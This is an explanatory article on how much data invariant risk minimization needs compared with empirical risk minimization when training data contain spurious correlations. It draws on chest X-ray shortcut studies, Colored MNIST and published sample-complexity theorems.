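# How much data invariant risk minimization needs compared with empirical risk minimization when training data contain spurious correlations

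## Spurious correlations, environments and the two training rules

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a method for training a predictive model on data from several sources, such as several hospitals, so that the model relies only on relationships that hold in every source. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as an alternative to empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary practice of pooling all the data and choosing the model with the lowest average error. The choice between them matters when the training data contain spurious correlations, which are statistical links between a feature and the outcome that hold in those data but weaken or reverse elsewhere. ERM uses any link that lowers the average error. IRM must also determine which links change from source to source, and this second statistical task has its own data requirements.

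### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. The network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.

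Much of the higher AUROC reflected differences between the hospitals rather than the condition of patients' lungs. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, and ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861. Within each hospital, the pooled model did about as well as a model trained only on that hospital's data, with AUROCs of 0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 against 0.750 at the NIH. The increase to 0.931 therefore came from comparisons between patients at different hospitals.

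Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation. They drew cohorts of 20,000 patients with the same overall pneumonia rate and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at each hospital, the model scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap between internal and external performance was significant for all four unbalanced cohorts and not for the balanced one.

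COVID-19 research supplied more extreme cases. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced a common design in which all positive X-rays come from one collection and all negative ones from another. Their networks lost half their predictive performance on outside data and relied partly on the markers that show the body's left or right side. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that many studies took their negative images from a collection of children aged one to five, so a model could score well by telling children from adults.

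Better networks have not removed the problem. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, could still identify the source of an image almost perfectly across four large public collections. One of their models, trained on a Spanish collection, fell from an AUROC of 0.944 on images from that collection to 0.646 on images from Stanford, though differences in labelling and patient mix may account for part of such a drop. Only testing on outside data can reveal the drop, and such testing is uncommon. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, could confirm independent external validation in 173 of 705 studies.

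### Environments and features

An environment is a source of data with its own distribution. Different hospitals, scanners or periods of data collection can be separate environments if their data distributions differ. Two random halves of a single dataset are not separate environments, because both follow the same distribution.

An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in all environments, while a spurious feature's relation to the label changes between environments. In the pneumonia example, lung opacity is plausibly invariant, and the style of a hospital's side markers is spurious. A set of features is invariant if, once their values are known, the environment gives no further information about the label. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that, in a known causal graph and under two conditions on the environments, a set of features is invariant exactly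 when it contains every direct cause of the label and none of the label's direct or indirect effects. Several sets can meet this requirement, and the smallest contains only the direct causes.

The optimal invariant predictor, which IRM aims to find, is the best predictor that uses only invariant features. It guards against the worst case, in which the spurious relation has changed in a new environment, but it ignores information that would help in environments where the relation has stayed the same.

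### The two rules in formulas

Suppose environment $e$ supplies $n_e$ examples, each consisting of an input $x_i^e$ and a label $y_i^e$, and let $n$ be the total. A loss function $\ell$ measures how bad a prediction is. ERM solves

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e} \ell\big(f(x_i^e),\,y_i^e\big).$$

The environment index does no work here: shuffling all the examples together would leave the answer unchanged. IRM keeps the environments apart. Write $R^e(f)$ for the risk in environment $e$, meaning the expected loss of predictor $f$ there, and split the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The IRM problem is

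$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The first part rewards accurate predictions. The constraint requires a single $w$ to be the best possible classifier, given the representation, in each environment separately; $\bar w$ stands for any rival classifier. If $\Phi$ passes on a spurious feature, the best weight on it will generally differ between environments, so no single $w$ can be best in all of them.

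This is a two-level problem, since every constraint contains an optimisation of its own, and solving it directly is hard. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_{e}\Big[\, R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big].$$

Now $\Phi$ produces the prediction itself and $w$ is a single number fixed at 1. Fixing $w$ does not restrict the predictor in principle, because $\Phi$ can absorb any rescaling. The term $\nabla_{w|w=1.0}$ is the slope of the risk with respect to $w$ at $w=1$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. At $\lambda=0$, IRMv1 reduces to ERM with equal weight on each environment.

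With squared loss, $R^e(w\cdot\Phi)$ is the average of $(w\,\Phi(X^e)-Y^e)^2$, an upward-opening parabola in $w$. A parabola is flat only at its bottom, so a zero slope at $w=1$ means that the classifier is optimal, in that no rescaling of the predictions would lower the error in that environment. The same argument holds for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, because that risk is also convex in $w$, as *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) notes. However, the check compares the predictor only with rescaled copies of itself. A predictor that always outputs zero passes it, and only the loss term rules that predictor out.

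A small regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues makes the mechanism visible. A feature $X_1$ causes the outcome $Y$, and $Y$ causes a second feature $X_2$:

$$X_1\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+N(0,1).$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. With equal amounts of data from each, ERM learns $0.0625\,X_1+0.9375\,X_2$, which relies almost entirely on the effect, $X_2$. The slope of its risk at $w=1$ is about $+0.59$ in the first environment and $-0.59$ in the second. These slopes cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM stops there, but IRMv1 squares them before adding, so both increase its penalty. The predictor $\hat Y=X_1$ has slope zero in each environment, but its mean squared error across the two is 15, against 0.94 for ERM. The invariant predictor is therefore much less accurate on the training data, and is better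 only when something disturbs $X_2$.

The invariance condition compares environments only at values of the representation that occur in more than one of them, so it does not rule out a pneumonia model that perfectly identifies the hospital. Suppose each hospital is one environment, and the model recognises the hospital and outputs only its pneumonia rate. That output is the best available constant within each hospital, so rescaling cannot improve it and the penalty is zero. Ahuja and colleagues also identify overlap between the environments' representations as an unstated assumption of IRM. IRM may therefore stop a model from relying on a portable scanner that several hospitals use at different rates for sick patients, but it cannot do this for a mark found only in one hospital's images unless the environments are drawn differently.

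### How a feature comes to correlate with the label

Ahuja and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms, and whether ERM needs replacing depends on which one is present. In the diagrams below, an arrow means "influences", "shape" stands for the invariant feature and "colour" for the spurious one.

| Mechanism | Diagram | Label given all the features | ERM's target with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
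| Selection that leaves a covariate shift | shape → label → inclusion in the data ← colour | Same in every environment | Right |
| Confounder | shape → label ← hidden variable → colour | Changes | Wrong |
| Anti-causal feature | shape → label → colour | Changes | Wrong |

Under selection, colour and label are unrelated in the wider population. They become correlated in the data because whoever collected it favoured some combinations, for example by keeping most images whose colour matches the label and few of the others. If shape completely determines the label, colour adds no information once shape is known. This is a case of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs differs between environments but the label depends on the full input in the same way in each. With unlimited data, ERM learns that dependence and ignores colour, provided that the model class contains the true relationship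 and the environments cover the same range of inputs.

A confounder is an unobserved variable that influences both a feature and the label. Frailty could be a confounder in the pneumonia data because it raises the risk of pneumonia and also leads staff to bring a portable scanner to the bed. Traces of the portable scanner then provide information about the patient, but how much depends on local habits in using these scanners.

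An anti-causal feature is an effect of the label. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes the typical clinical case, the chest drain that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung). The drain is excellent evidence of pneumothorax in an archive of treated patients, but Zech and colleagues observe that it is useless in an emergency department, because the patients who most need the diagnosis do not have a drain yet.

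With a confounder or an anti-causal feature, the best predictor for the pooled data uses the spurious feature. In the linear and polynomial models that Ahuja and colleagues analyse, ERM stays biased even with infinite data, because a larger sample only brings it closer to that predictor.

### Colored MNIST

The standard test case is simple enough to work by hand. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 get a preliminary label of 0, and digits 5 to 9 get a preliminary label of 1. Flipping a random 25% of these labels gives the final labels. Each image is then coloured red or green. Colour is an anti-causal feature because it is chosen based on the final label, and it agrees with that label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

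A rule that reads only the shape of the digit is therefore right 75% of the time everywhere. A rule that reads only colour is right 85% of the time in training, if the two environments are equally large. A model with access to both has to decide what to do when they conflict. Where colour agrees with the label at rate $c$, shape is right and colour wrong in a fraction $0.75(1-c)$ of all images, while colour is right and shape wrong in a fraction $0.25c$. Hence

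$$P(\text{shape is right}\mid\text{conflict})=\frac{0.75(1-c)}{0.75(1-c)+0.25c}.$$

| Environment | Colour rule correct | Shape rule correct | Shape right when the two conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, first | 90% | 75% | 25% |
| Training, second | 80% | 75% | 43% |
| Training, pooled | 85% | 75% | 35% |
| Test | 10% | 75% | 96% |

In training, then, the best decision is to follow colour whenever it conflicts with shape, and ERM meets its objective by doing so. In the test environment, the same rule is wrong nine times out of ten. The design depends on the 25% label noise, which limits shape to 75% accuracy and so makes colour the better predictor in training. In any new environment where colour agreed with the label more than 75% of the time, the colour rule would still beat the optimal invariant predictor.

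Label noise can also make selection behave like the other two mechanisms. If colours were random and someone kept images according to whether colour matched a label that is wrong a quarter of the time, the formula above would still apply, and the shift would no longer be a covariate shift. Diagnostic labels usually contain errors, and Rafferty and Rajan describe frequent ones in the automated labels of the large X-ray collections. ERM therefore can't be relied on to fix a selection problem in a clinical dataset.

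IRM can distinguish colour from shape because colour predicts the label with 90% accuracy in one training environment and 80% in the other. A predictor that follows colour with 85% confidence is underconfident in the first and overconfident in the second, and the slopes of its cross-entropy risk are about $-0.087$ and $+0.087$. A predictor that follows shape with 75% confidence has slope zero in both. But the colour predictor's squared slope is only 0.0075, while its loss is lower by 0.14 (0.42 against 0.56), so $\lambda$ must exceed roughly 19 for the shape predictor to have a lower IRMv1 objective than this particular colour predictor. With much heavier penalties, Arjovsky and colleagues got the intended result, 66.9% test accuracy against 17.1% for ERM.

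### Two meanings of "how much data"

Sample complexity is the number of samples that guarantees a stated accuracy with a stated probability. In Colored MNIST, there must be enough samples to distinguish 90% from 80%. With 25 images from each environment, the standard error of the estimated difference is 10 percentage points, as large as the difference. With 100 images from each it is 5 points, and with 1,000 about 1.6. These figures assume that colour has already been measured as a yes-or-no variable. The problem is harder for a network that starts from pixels, because it also has to find the feature.

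Environment complexity is the number of training environments needed to recover the optimal invariant predictor, usually assuming unlimited samples in each. In Colored MNIST, if colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both training environments, it would have passed every test of invariance, regardless of the number of images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary it. Two environments were enough for Colored MNIST, but the theorem that Arjovsky and colleagues prove for linear models requires a number that grows with the dimension of the input.

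When the number of patients is fixed, having more environments means having fewer samples in each. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) treats the two quantities separately and finds that fewer environments tend to leave more candidate sets of invariant features, while too few samples per environment bias the estimate of each environment's own relationship between features and outcome. When data are scarce, it suggests merging similar environments, which improves precision but loses some power to tell stable features from unstable ones.

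ERM's guarantees concern a different target. Its sample complexity measures how fast the model approaches the lowest achievable average loss on the pooled distribution, and in Colored MNIST the predictor that achieves this loss relies on colour. Ahuja and colleagues caution that comparing sample sizes alone can therefore make ERM appear to need less data when the two methods are converging on different predictors.

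## Theorems on the number of samples

Ahuja and colleagues were the first to analyze how IRM behaves with a finite number of samples. They published their theorems in 2021 and a corrected version in 2022, after two other researchers found an error. Each theorem gives a number of samples that is enough for ERM or IRM to come close to its own target with a stated probability.

They also show why the optimal invariant predictor is a sensible target for squared loss (Proposition 1). Suppose the mean and variance of the outcome, given the invariant features, are the same across environments. The predictor's mean squared error then equals that variance in every environment. Suppose also that in at least one possible environment the other features add no information. Then no predictor can have a lower error in that environment, so none can have a lower worst-case error.

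### A constraint with slack

The exact IRM constraint is useless with finite data, because even a perfectly invariant predictor will have estimated slopes slightly different from zero. Ahuja and colleagues therefore allow some slack. Let $\pi^e$ be the share of the data that comes from environment $e$, and define

$$R(\Phi)=\sum_e \pi^e R^e(\Phi),\qquad R'(\Phi)=\sum_e \pi^e\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 .$$

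$R$ is the average loss and $R'$ is the average squared slope, which is the IRMv1 penalty weighted by the size of each environment. With $\mathcal H$ for the set of candidate models, the relaxed problem is

$$\min_{\Phi\in\mathcal H} R(\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R'(\Phi)\le\epsilon .$$

Setting $\epsilon=0$ restores the exact constraint. The theorems are about the empirical version, which replaces $R$ and $R'$ with estimates from the sample. Without the constraint, this version is ERM.

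How small the slack $\epsilon$ must be depends on the problem. In the regression example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, ERM's solution has slopes of about $\pm0.59$ and therefore a penalty of 0.35, so a slack of 0.1 excludes it. In Colored MNIST, the colour predictor's penalty is only 0.0075, so a slack of 0.1 or even 0.01 admits it, and its average loss is lower than the shape predictor's.

The theorems apply to exact solutions of this constrained problem. IRMv1 instead adds the penalty to the loss and minimizes the sum by gradient descent, which may not find the best model in the class.

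### Turning the penalty into a plain average

The standard tools for bounding the number of samples needed apply to averages of independent terms. The average loss has this form, but the penalty does not, because it contains the square of an average. Squaring the slope measured in the sample would also overstate the penalty on average, because squared noise does not cancel out.

Ahuja and colleagues get around this with a simple identity. If $A$ and $B$ are independent and have the same distribution, then $\mathbb E[A]^2=\mathbb E[AB]$. Let $g_i^e$ be the slope that example $i$ in environment $e$ contributes, meaning the derivative of $\ell(w\cdot\Phi(x_i^e),y_i^e)$ with respect to $w$ at $w=1$. The estimator pairs up the examples within each environment, multiplies the two slopes in each pair and averages the products:

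$$\hat R'(\Phi)=\frac{2}{n}\sum_e\sum_{i=1}^{n_e/2} g^e_{2i-1}\,g^e_{2i}.$$

To see why this works, suppose each example's slope is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so the true slope is 0. The average slope of two examples is $\pm1$ half the time and 0 otherwise, so its square averages 0.5. The product of the two slopes is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, so it averages 0, which is the correct value. However, $n$ examples give only $n/2$ products.

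### From averages to sample counts

Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average can be far from its true value. For $m$ independent terms that all lie between $a$ and $b$ and have mean $\mu$,

$$P\big(|\text{average}-\mu|>t\big)\;\le\;2\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{2mt^2}{(b-a)^2}\Big).$$

For ERM, let $L$ be the largest possible size of the loss on one example, so that every term lies between $-L$ and $L$. The aim is a model whose expected loss is within $\nu$ of the lowest in the class. For this it is enough to estimate every candidate's loss to within $\nu/2$: the chosen model may look better than it is by that much, and the best model may look worse by the same amount. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a larger error for one candidate. Adding up this probability over all $|\mathcal H|$ candidates, and requiring the total to be at most $\delta$, gives the textbook result that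 Ahuja and colleagues restate as Proposition 3:

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}.$$

The calculation for the penalty is the same with different inputs. Let $L'$ be the largest possible slope from one example. Each product then lies between $-L'^2$ and $L'^2$, and there are $n/2$ of them. Estimating every candidate's penalty to within $\epsilon/2$ takes

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}.$$

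The fourth power of $L'$ appears because the inequality squares the range of the terms, which is proportional to $L'^2$. The 16 replaces the 8 because pairing halves the number of terms.

Accurate estimates of the penalty do not yet guarantee a good model. Proposition 2 shows what it takes when one assumes nothing about the data except bounded losses and slopes. The empirical constraint must then admit exactly the models that the true constraint admits. This depends on $\kappa$, the smallest gap between any candidate's true penalty and the threshold $\epsilon$, and the sample count becomes

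$$n\;\ge\;\max\Big\{\frac{16L'^4}{\kappa^2},\,\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\Big\}\log\frac{4|\mathcal H|}{\delta}.$$

In a large class, $\kappa$ can be tiny. If a million candidates had penalties spread evenly between 0 and 1, one would lie within about 0.0000005 of the threshold, and with $L'=1$ and $\delta=0.05$ the bound would exceed $10^{15}$ samples. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* gives a more recent guarantee for recovering invariant sets of features, which also relies on a margin. The number of samples it needs to screen the candidate variables grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, and a separate estimation term dominates.

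The useful results therefore come from assumptions about how the spurious correlation arises.

### Covariate shift

Proposition 4 covers covariate shift, where ERM and IRM have the same target if the class contains the true relationship and the environments cover the same range of inputs. ERM needs the number of samples in Proposition 3, and IRM needs

$$n\;\ge\;\max\Big\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal H|}{\delta},\;\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\Big\}.$$

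The first term is almost the same as ERM's. The second ensures that the constraint does not reject the correct model by accident. Only that one model has to pass, so the size of the class does not enter. (The proof arrives at $\log(4/\delta)$ in the second term where the proposition has $\log(2/\delta)$, a small difference in practice.)

Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the two methods need similar amounts of data when the class is large. This is correct, but how large the class must be depends on the slack. With $L=L'=1$, $\nu=0.1$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the second term is about 590,000. The first term exceeds it only when the class is as large as the set of models with 34 weights stored at 32 bits each, at which point ERM's bound is about 600,000. In smaller classes, a strict constraint makes IRM's guarantee require many more samples than ERM's and brings no benefit, since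 ERM already has the right target.

### Confounders and anti-causal features

Proposition 5 is the main result in favour of IRM. It uses the linear model $Y=\beta^{\mathsf T}X+\eta$ for the outcome, where $\beta$ holds the coefficients of the optimal invariant predictor and $\eta$ is noise. The noise is independent of the invariant features, but a confounder or an anti-causal feature makes it correlate with the spurious ones. In environment $e$, $c^e=\mathbb E[X^e\eta^e]$ is that correlation and $\Sigma^e=\mathbb E[X^eX^{e\mathsf T}]$ is the matrix of second moments of the features.

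Proposition 17 proves that ERM stays biased in this model. By the usual least-squares formula, ERM's coefficients with unlimited data are $\beta+\bar\Sigma^{-1}\bar c$, where the second term is the bias and the bars denote averages over the pooled data. In the regression example, $\beta$ is $(1,0)$ and the bias is $(-0.9375,\,0.9375)$.

For IRM, Proposition 5 states that if

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta},$$

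then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every solution $\hat\Phi$ satisfies $\|\hat\Phi-\beta\|^2\le\epsilon$. The proof has three steps:

1. With this many samples, the estimated penalty of every candidate is within $\epsilon/2$ of its true value.
2. The empirical problem uses the stricter threshold $\epsilon/2$, so any model that passes has a true penalty of at most $\epsilon$.
3. An assumption about the environments ensures that any such model lies within $\sqrt\epsilon$ of $\beta$.

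The bound does not include $\nu$ or $L$ because the argument does not use the average loss. Every candidate model that satisfies the constraint is already close to the target, regardless of which has the lowest loss. The predictor that always outputs zero would also satisfy the constraint, so the theorem excludes it by requiring every candidate to have squared length above some $\omega>0$.

The same formula covers confounders and anti-causal features, which Ahuja and colleagues list separately in their conference slides. In the linear model, both act only through $c^e$, so the bound gives no reason to expect one to need more data than the other. In experiments by Ahuja and colleagues, however, the confounded version looked harder.

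Proposition 6 extends the result to outcomes that are polynomials of degree $p$ in the invariant features. The proof treats all products of up to $p$ inputs as new features and applies the linear theorem to them. The formula has the same form, but the number of features grows quickly with $p$. The proof counts reorderings of the same product separately, so ten inputs become 110 features for $p=2$ and 1,110 for $p=3$.

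### The bounds in numbers

Suppose that $L=L'=1$, that the class contains a million models and that the failure probability $\delta$ is 0.05. Then $\log(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)$ is about 17.5, and the bounds give these sample counts:

| Method and setting | $\nu=0.1$, $\epsilon=0.1$ | $\nu=0.1$, $\epsilon=0.01$ | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, any setting | 14,000 | 14,000 | Loss within $\nu$ of the lowest on the pooled distribution |
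| IRM, covariate shift | 14,600 | 590,000 | The same as for ERM |
| IRM, confounder or anti-causal feature | 28,000 | 2.8 million | Coefficients within $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the optimal invariant predictor |

The size of the model class has little effect on the number of samples needed. In the confounded case with $\epsilon=0.1$, doubling the class to two million models adds about 550 samples for ERM and 1,100 for IRM. Precision has a much larger effect, since reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of samples by 100 and improves the guaranteed distance from 0.32 to 0.1. Halving the distance always takes 16 times as many samples.

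In the confounded case, the sample counts for ERM and IRM come with different guarantees, so they do not show that IRM needs twice as much data. ERM's 14,000 samples guarantee a loss close to the lowest possible on the pooled data, but in the regression example the model with the lowest loss has coefficients 1.33 away from the invariant predictor's. IRM's 28,000 samples guarantee a distance of at most 0.32. Setting both tolerances to 0.1 also does not make the two tasks equally hard, because $\nu$ is a difference in loss, whereas $\epsilon$ is both a squared slope and a squared distance between coefficients.

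### Upper bounds only

Each formula gives a sufficient number of samples, but fewer may also be enough, and several steps in the proofs make the bounds larger than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality uses the full range of the terms even when most of them vary little. For ERM, the proof uses a range of $-L$ to $L$ for the loss, although squared loss and cross-entropy are never negative. Using 0 to $L$ instead reduces the 14,000 samples to 3,500. The same reduction does not apply to IRM, because the products of slopes in its penalty can be negative. The ratio between the two bounds therefore rises from 2 to 8, although neither method has changed.

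On Colored MNIST, the bound requires far more data than was needed in practice. To distinguish the colour predictor's penalty of 0.0075 from the shape predictor's penalty of zero, the estimates must be accurate to within about 0.00375. For a million candidates and $L'=1$, the Hoeffding calculation requires about 5 million images. MNIST has 70,000, but Arjovsky and colleagues still got IRMv1 to rely mostly on shape.

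Even the dependence on $1/\epsilon^2$ may come from the method of proof. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under a Gaussian model with sufficiently diverse environments, the best achievable squared error in locating the invariant features shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so a squared error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ samples. The sample counts in the table are therefore poor guides to planning a study. The theory is more reliable about which predictor each method approaches.

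### What the assumptions require

The bounds assume that losses and slopes are limited in size, so they don't apply to Gaussian variables or, therefore, to the regression example. Larger limits also raise the sample counts well above those for $L=L'=1$. If outcomes and predictions both range from $-1$ to 1, the squared loss and the slope from a single example can both reach 4. With $\nu=\epsilon=0.1$, ERM's bound then rises to 224,000 and IRM's bound in the confounded case to 7.2 million. The ratio between them grows from 2 to 32 because IRM's bound depends on the fourth power of $L'$.

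The class must also contain the invariant predictor. A list of a million linear models is unlikely to include exactly the right coefficients, so Ahuja and colleagues extend the theorem to all coefficient vectors whose squared length lies between $\omega$ and an upper limit $\Omega$. With $d$ input features, the bound becomes

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{32L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\Big[d\log\frac{16C'\sqrt{\Omega d}}{\epsilon}+\log\frac{2}{\delta}\Big],$$

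where $C'$ limits how fast the penalty changes as the coefficients change. With every constant set to 1, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this gives 211,000 samples for 10 features and 2.4 million for 100.

The most demanding assumption is the one behind the third step of the proof. Let $u=\Phi-\beta$ be a model's error. In the linear model, its slope in environment $e$ is

$$2\,\Phi^{\mathsf T}v^e,\qquad v^e=\Sigma^e u-c^e .$$

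A model thus has a small penalty when $\Phi$ is nearly perpendicular to $v^e$ in every environment. If the vectors from the different environments together cover all $d$ directions, no model of reasonable length can be nearly perpendicular to all of them. Assumption 7 requires this for every $u$ with $\|u\|^2\ge\epsilon$, and it sets a minimum strength: the smallest eigenvalue of $\sum_e v^ev^{e\mathsf T}$ must be at least $1/(4\pi_{\min})$, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the share of the smallest environment. (The proof uses this minimum divided by $\omega$.)

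Covering $d$ directions takes at least $d$ vectors, so the theorem requires at least as many environments as input features. If each hospital is one environment, a model that uses 50 laboratory values as inputs would need data from at least 50 hospitals. For polynomials of degree $p$, the required number of environments is of order $d^p$. Colored MNIST has two environments and hundreds of pixels, so Proposition 5 does not explain why IRM succeeds there.

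The assumption also limits how small $\epsilon$ can be. Because the noise is independent of the invariant features, $\beta$ is perpendicular to every $c^e$. As the error $u$ shrinks, $v^e$ approaches $-c^e$, and the vectors no longer cover the direction of $\beta$. If the environments are equally large and the mean square of the features is at most $\rho$ in any direction, the assumption fails whenever $\epsilon$ is below $1/(4\rho^2)$. For $\rho=1$ this limit is 0.25, above both values of $\epsilon$ in the table. So for a fixed set of hospitals and fixed units of measurement, Proposition 5 does not establish that IRM's error goes to zero as the number of patients grows, though a different proof might.

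### The error in the first proof

The minimum strength in Assumption 7 is part of the correction to the 2021 version of Ahuja and colleagues' paper. In that version, they used a weaker condition from Arjovsky and colleagues, linear general position, which requires the vectors to span enough directions but not by any particular margin. From this they drew the stronger conclusion that every solution equals $\beta$ multiplied by a number close to 1, which would mean that IRM gives spurious features a weight of exactly zero after a finite number of samples.

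That conclusion was too strong. The penalty is zero at $\beta$ and changes continuously with the coefficients, so any model close enough to $\beta$ satisfies a constraint that allows a small positive penalty. If the class is rich enough, some of these models put a small weight on a spurious feature.

Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai found the error, which the erratum does not describe. The proof appears to have misapplied linear general position. If a model's slope is small in every environment, then each environment has some rescaling $w_e$ close to 1 that makes the slope exactly zero. The proof used these rescaled models to form the vectors $\Sigma^e(w_e\Phi-\beta)-c^e$ and assumed that these vectors span all directions. But general position concerns a single error vector common to all environments, and here each environment has its own, $w_e\Phi-\beta$.

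The corrected theorem concludes only that solutions lie within $\sqrt\epsilon$ of $\beta$. The formula for the number of samples is the same as before, and the erratum states that the main findings have not changed. The corrected version omits two secondary results from the first version, which were that the number of samples grows with the square of the input dimension for finite classes and with its cube for infinite classes.

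### A guarantee without the rank condition

The two researchers who found the error had already questioned this kind of assumption in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai, 2022), which argues that general-position conditions become much stronger when samples are finite. With unlimited data, only exactly dependent vectors cause trouble, and almost no set of environments produces them. Nearly dependent vectors, which are common, cause the same trouble when data are finite.

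They drop the condition and change the question. Training and test environments are now random draws from one population of environments, and the theorem asks whether a representation that looks approximately invariant in the training environments will also be approximately invariant in the next one drawn. Here $\epsilon$ limits the slope itself, not its square. With $m$ training environments, the number of samples needed in each is

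$$\frac{4dL^2}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac{2dm}{\delta}+d^2\log\Big(1+\frac{8d^{3/2}}{\epsilon}\Big)\Big),$$

where $L$ is again a bounding constant. For 10 features, $L=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and 100,000 environments, this comes to 3.2 million samples per environment. The number of environments matters little in this formula, but the theorem separately requires it to be of order $d^4$.

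These counts are far higher than those of Ahuja and colleagues. The guarantee is also weaker in one respect, because it ensures that a representation stays approximately invariant in most environments from the same population, but not that it excludes spurious features. Parulekar and colleagues point out that if all environments in the population were identical, even ERM's solution would count as invariant.

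## Theorems on the number of environments

The sample counts of Ahuja and colleagues hold for IRM only if there are at least as many environments as input features. Collecting more data from the same environments, such as more patients from the same hospitals, does not help meet that requirement. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) identifies two shortages in IRM, too few environments and too few examples in each. Most theorems on environment complexity assume unlimited data in each environment, so any remaining failure comes from the environments themselves.

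### General position

Arjovsky and colleagues proved the first such theorem. In their linear model, the outcome depends on some hidden invariant variables plus noise. The inputs are a linear mixture of these variables and of others that may correlate with the noise. Let $d$ be the number of inputs and $r$ the rank of the representation, meaning the number of independent directions it keeps. If more than

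$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

training environments lie in linear general position, then a representation of rank $r$ that is invariant in all of them is invariant in every other environment too. General position, the spanning condition from the first proof of Ahuja and colleagues, here means that the vectors $\Sigma^e u-c^e$ span more than $d-r$ directions for every non-zero $u$.

With 50 inputs, a representation that keeps one direction needs 100 environments, one that keeps 10 needs 46, and one that keeps 25 needs 28. Representations that keep more directions need fewer environments because the same classifier must then be optimal along more directions at once.

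Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic. One of their simulations had 20 inputs, 10 of which caused the outcome. The formula requires 13 environments for a representation that keeps the causes. They used three, with 1,000 samples, and IRMv1 still estimated the coefficients orders of magnitude more accurately than ERM in most cases. They suspected that two environments are often enough because, in many problems, only the invariant features can give matching predictions in both. They could not find a non-linear version of general position that would let them prove this.

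### A threshold at the number of spurious dimensions

The formula of Arjovsky and colleagues gives a sufficient number of environments and leaves open what happens below it. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, answered this for a simple classification model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, with the same probabilities in every environment. Given the label, the invariant features $z_c$ and the spurious features $z_s$ follow normal distributions:

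$$z_c\sim N(y\,\mu_c,\;\sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_s\sim N(y\,\mu_e,\;\sigma_e^2 I).$$

Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment. The learner observes a mixture of the two groups and can, in principle, recover both from it. Let $d_s$ be the number of spurious dimensions and $E$ the number of training environments.

Theorem 5.1 assumes a linear mixture and a linear representation. If $E>d_s$ and the environments meet some non-degeneracy conditions, every representation that satisfies the IRM constraint and has a nonzero best classifier ignores the spurious features. If $E\le d_s$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses the spurious features and has a lower loss than the optimal invariant predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the optimal invariant predictor solves the IRM problem if and only if $E>d_s$.

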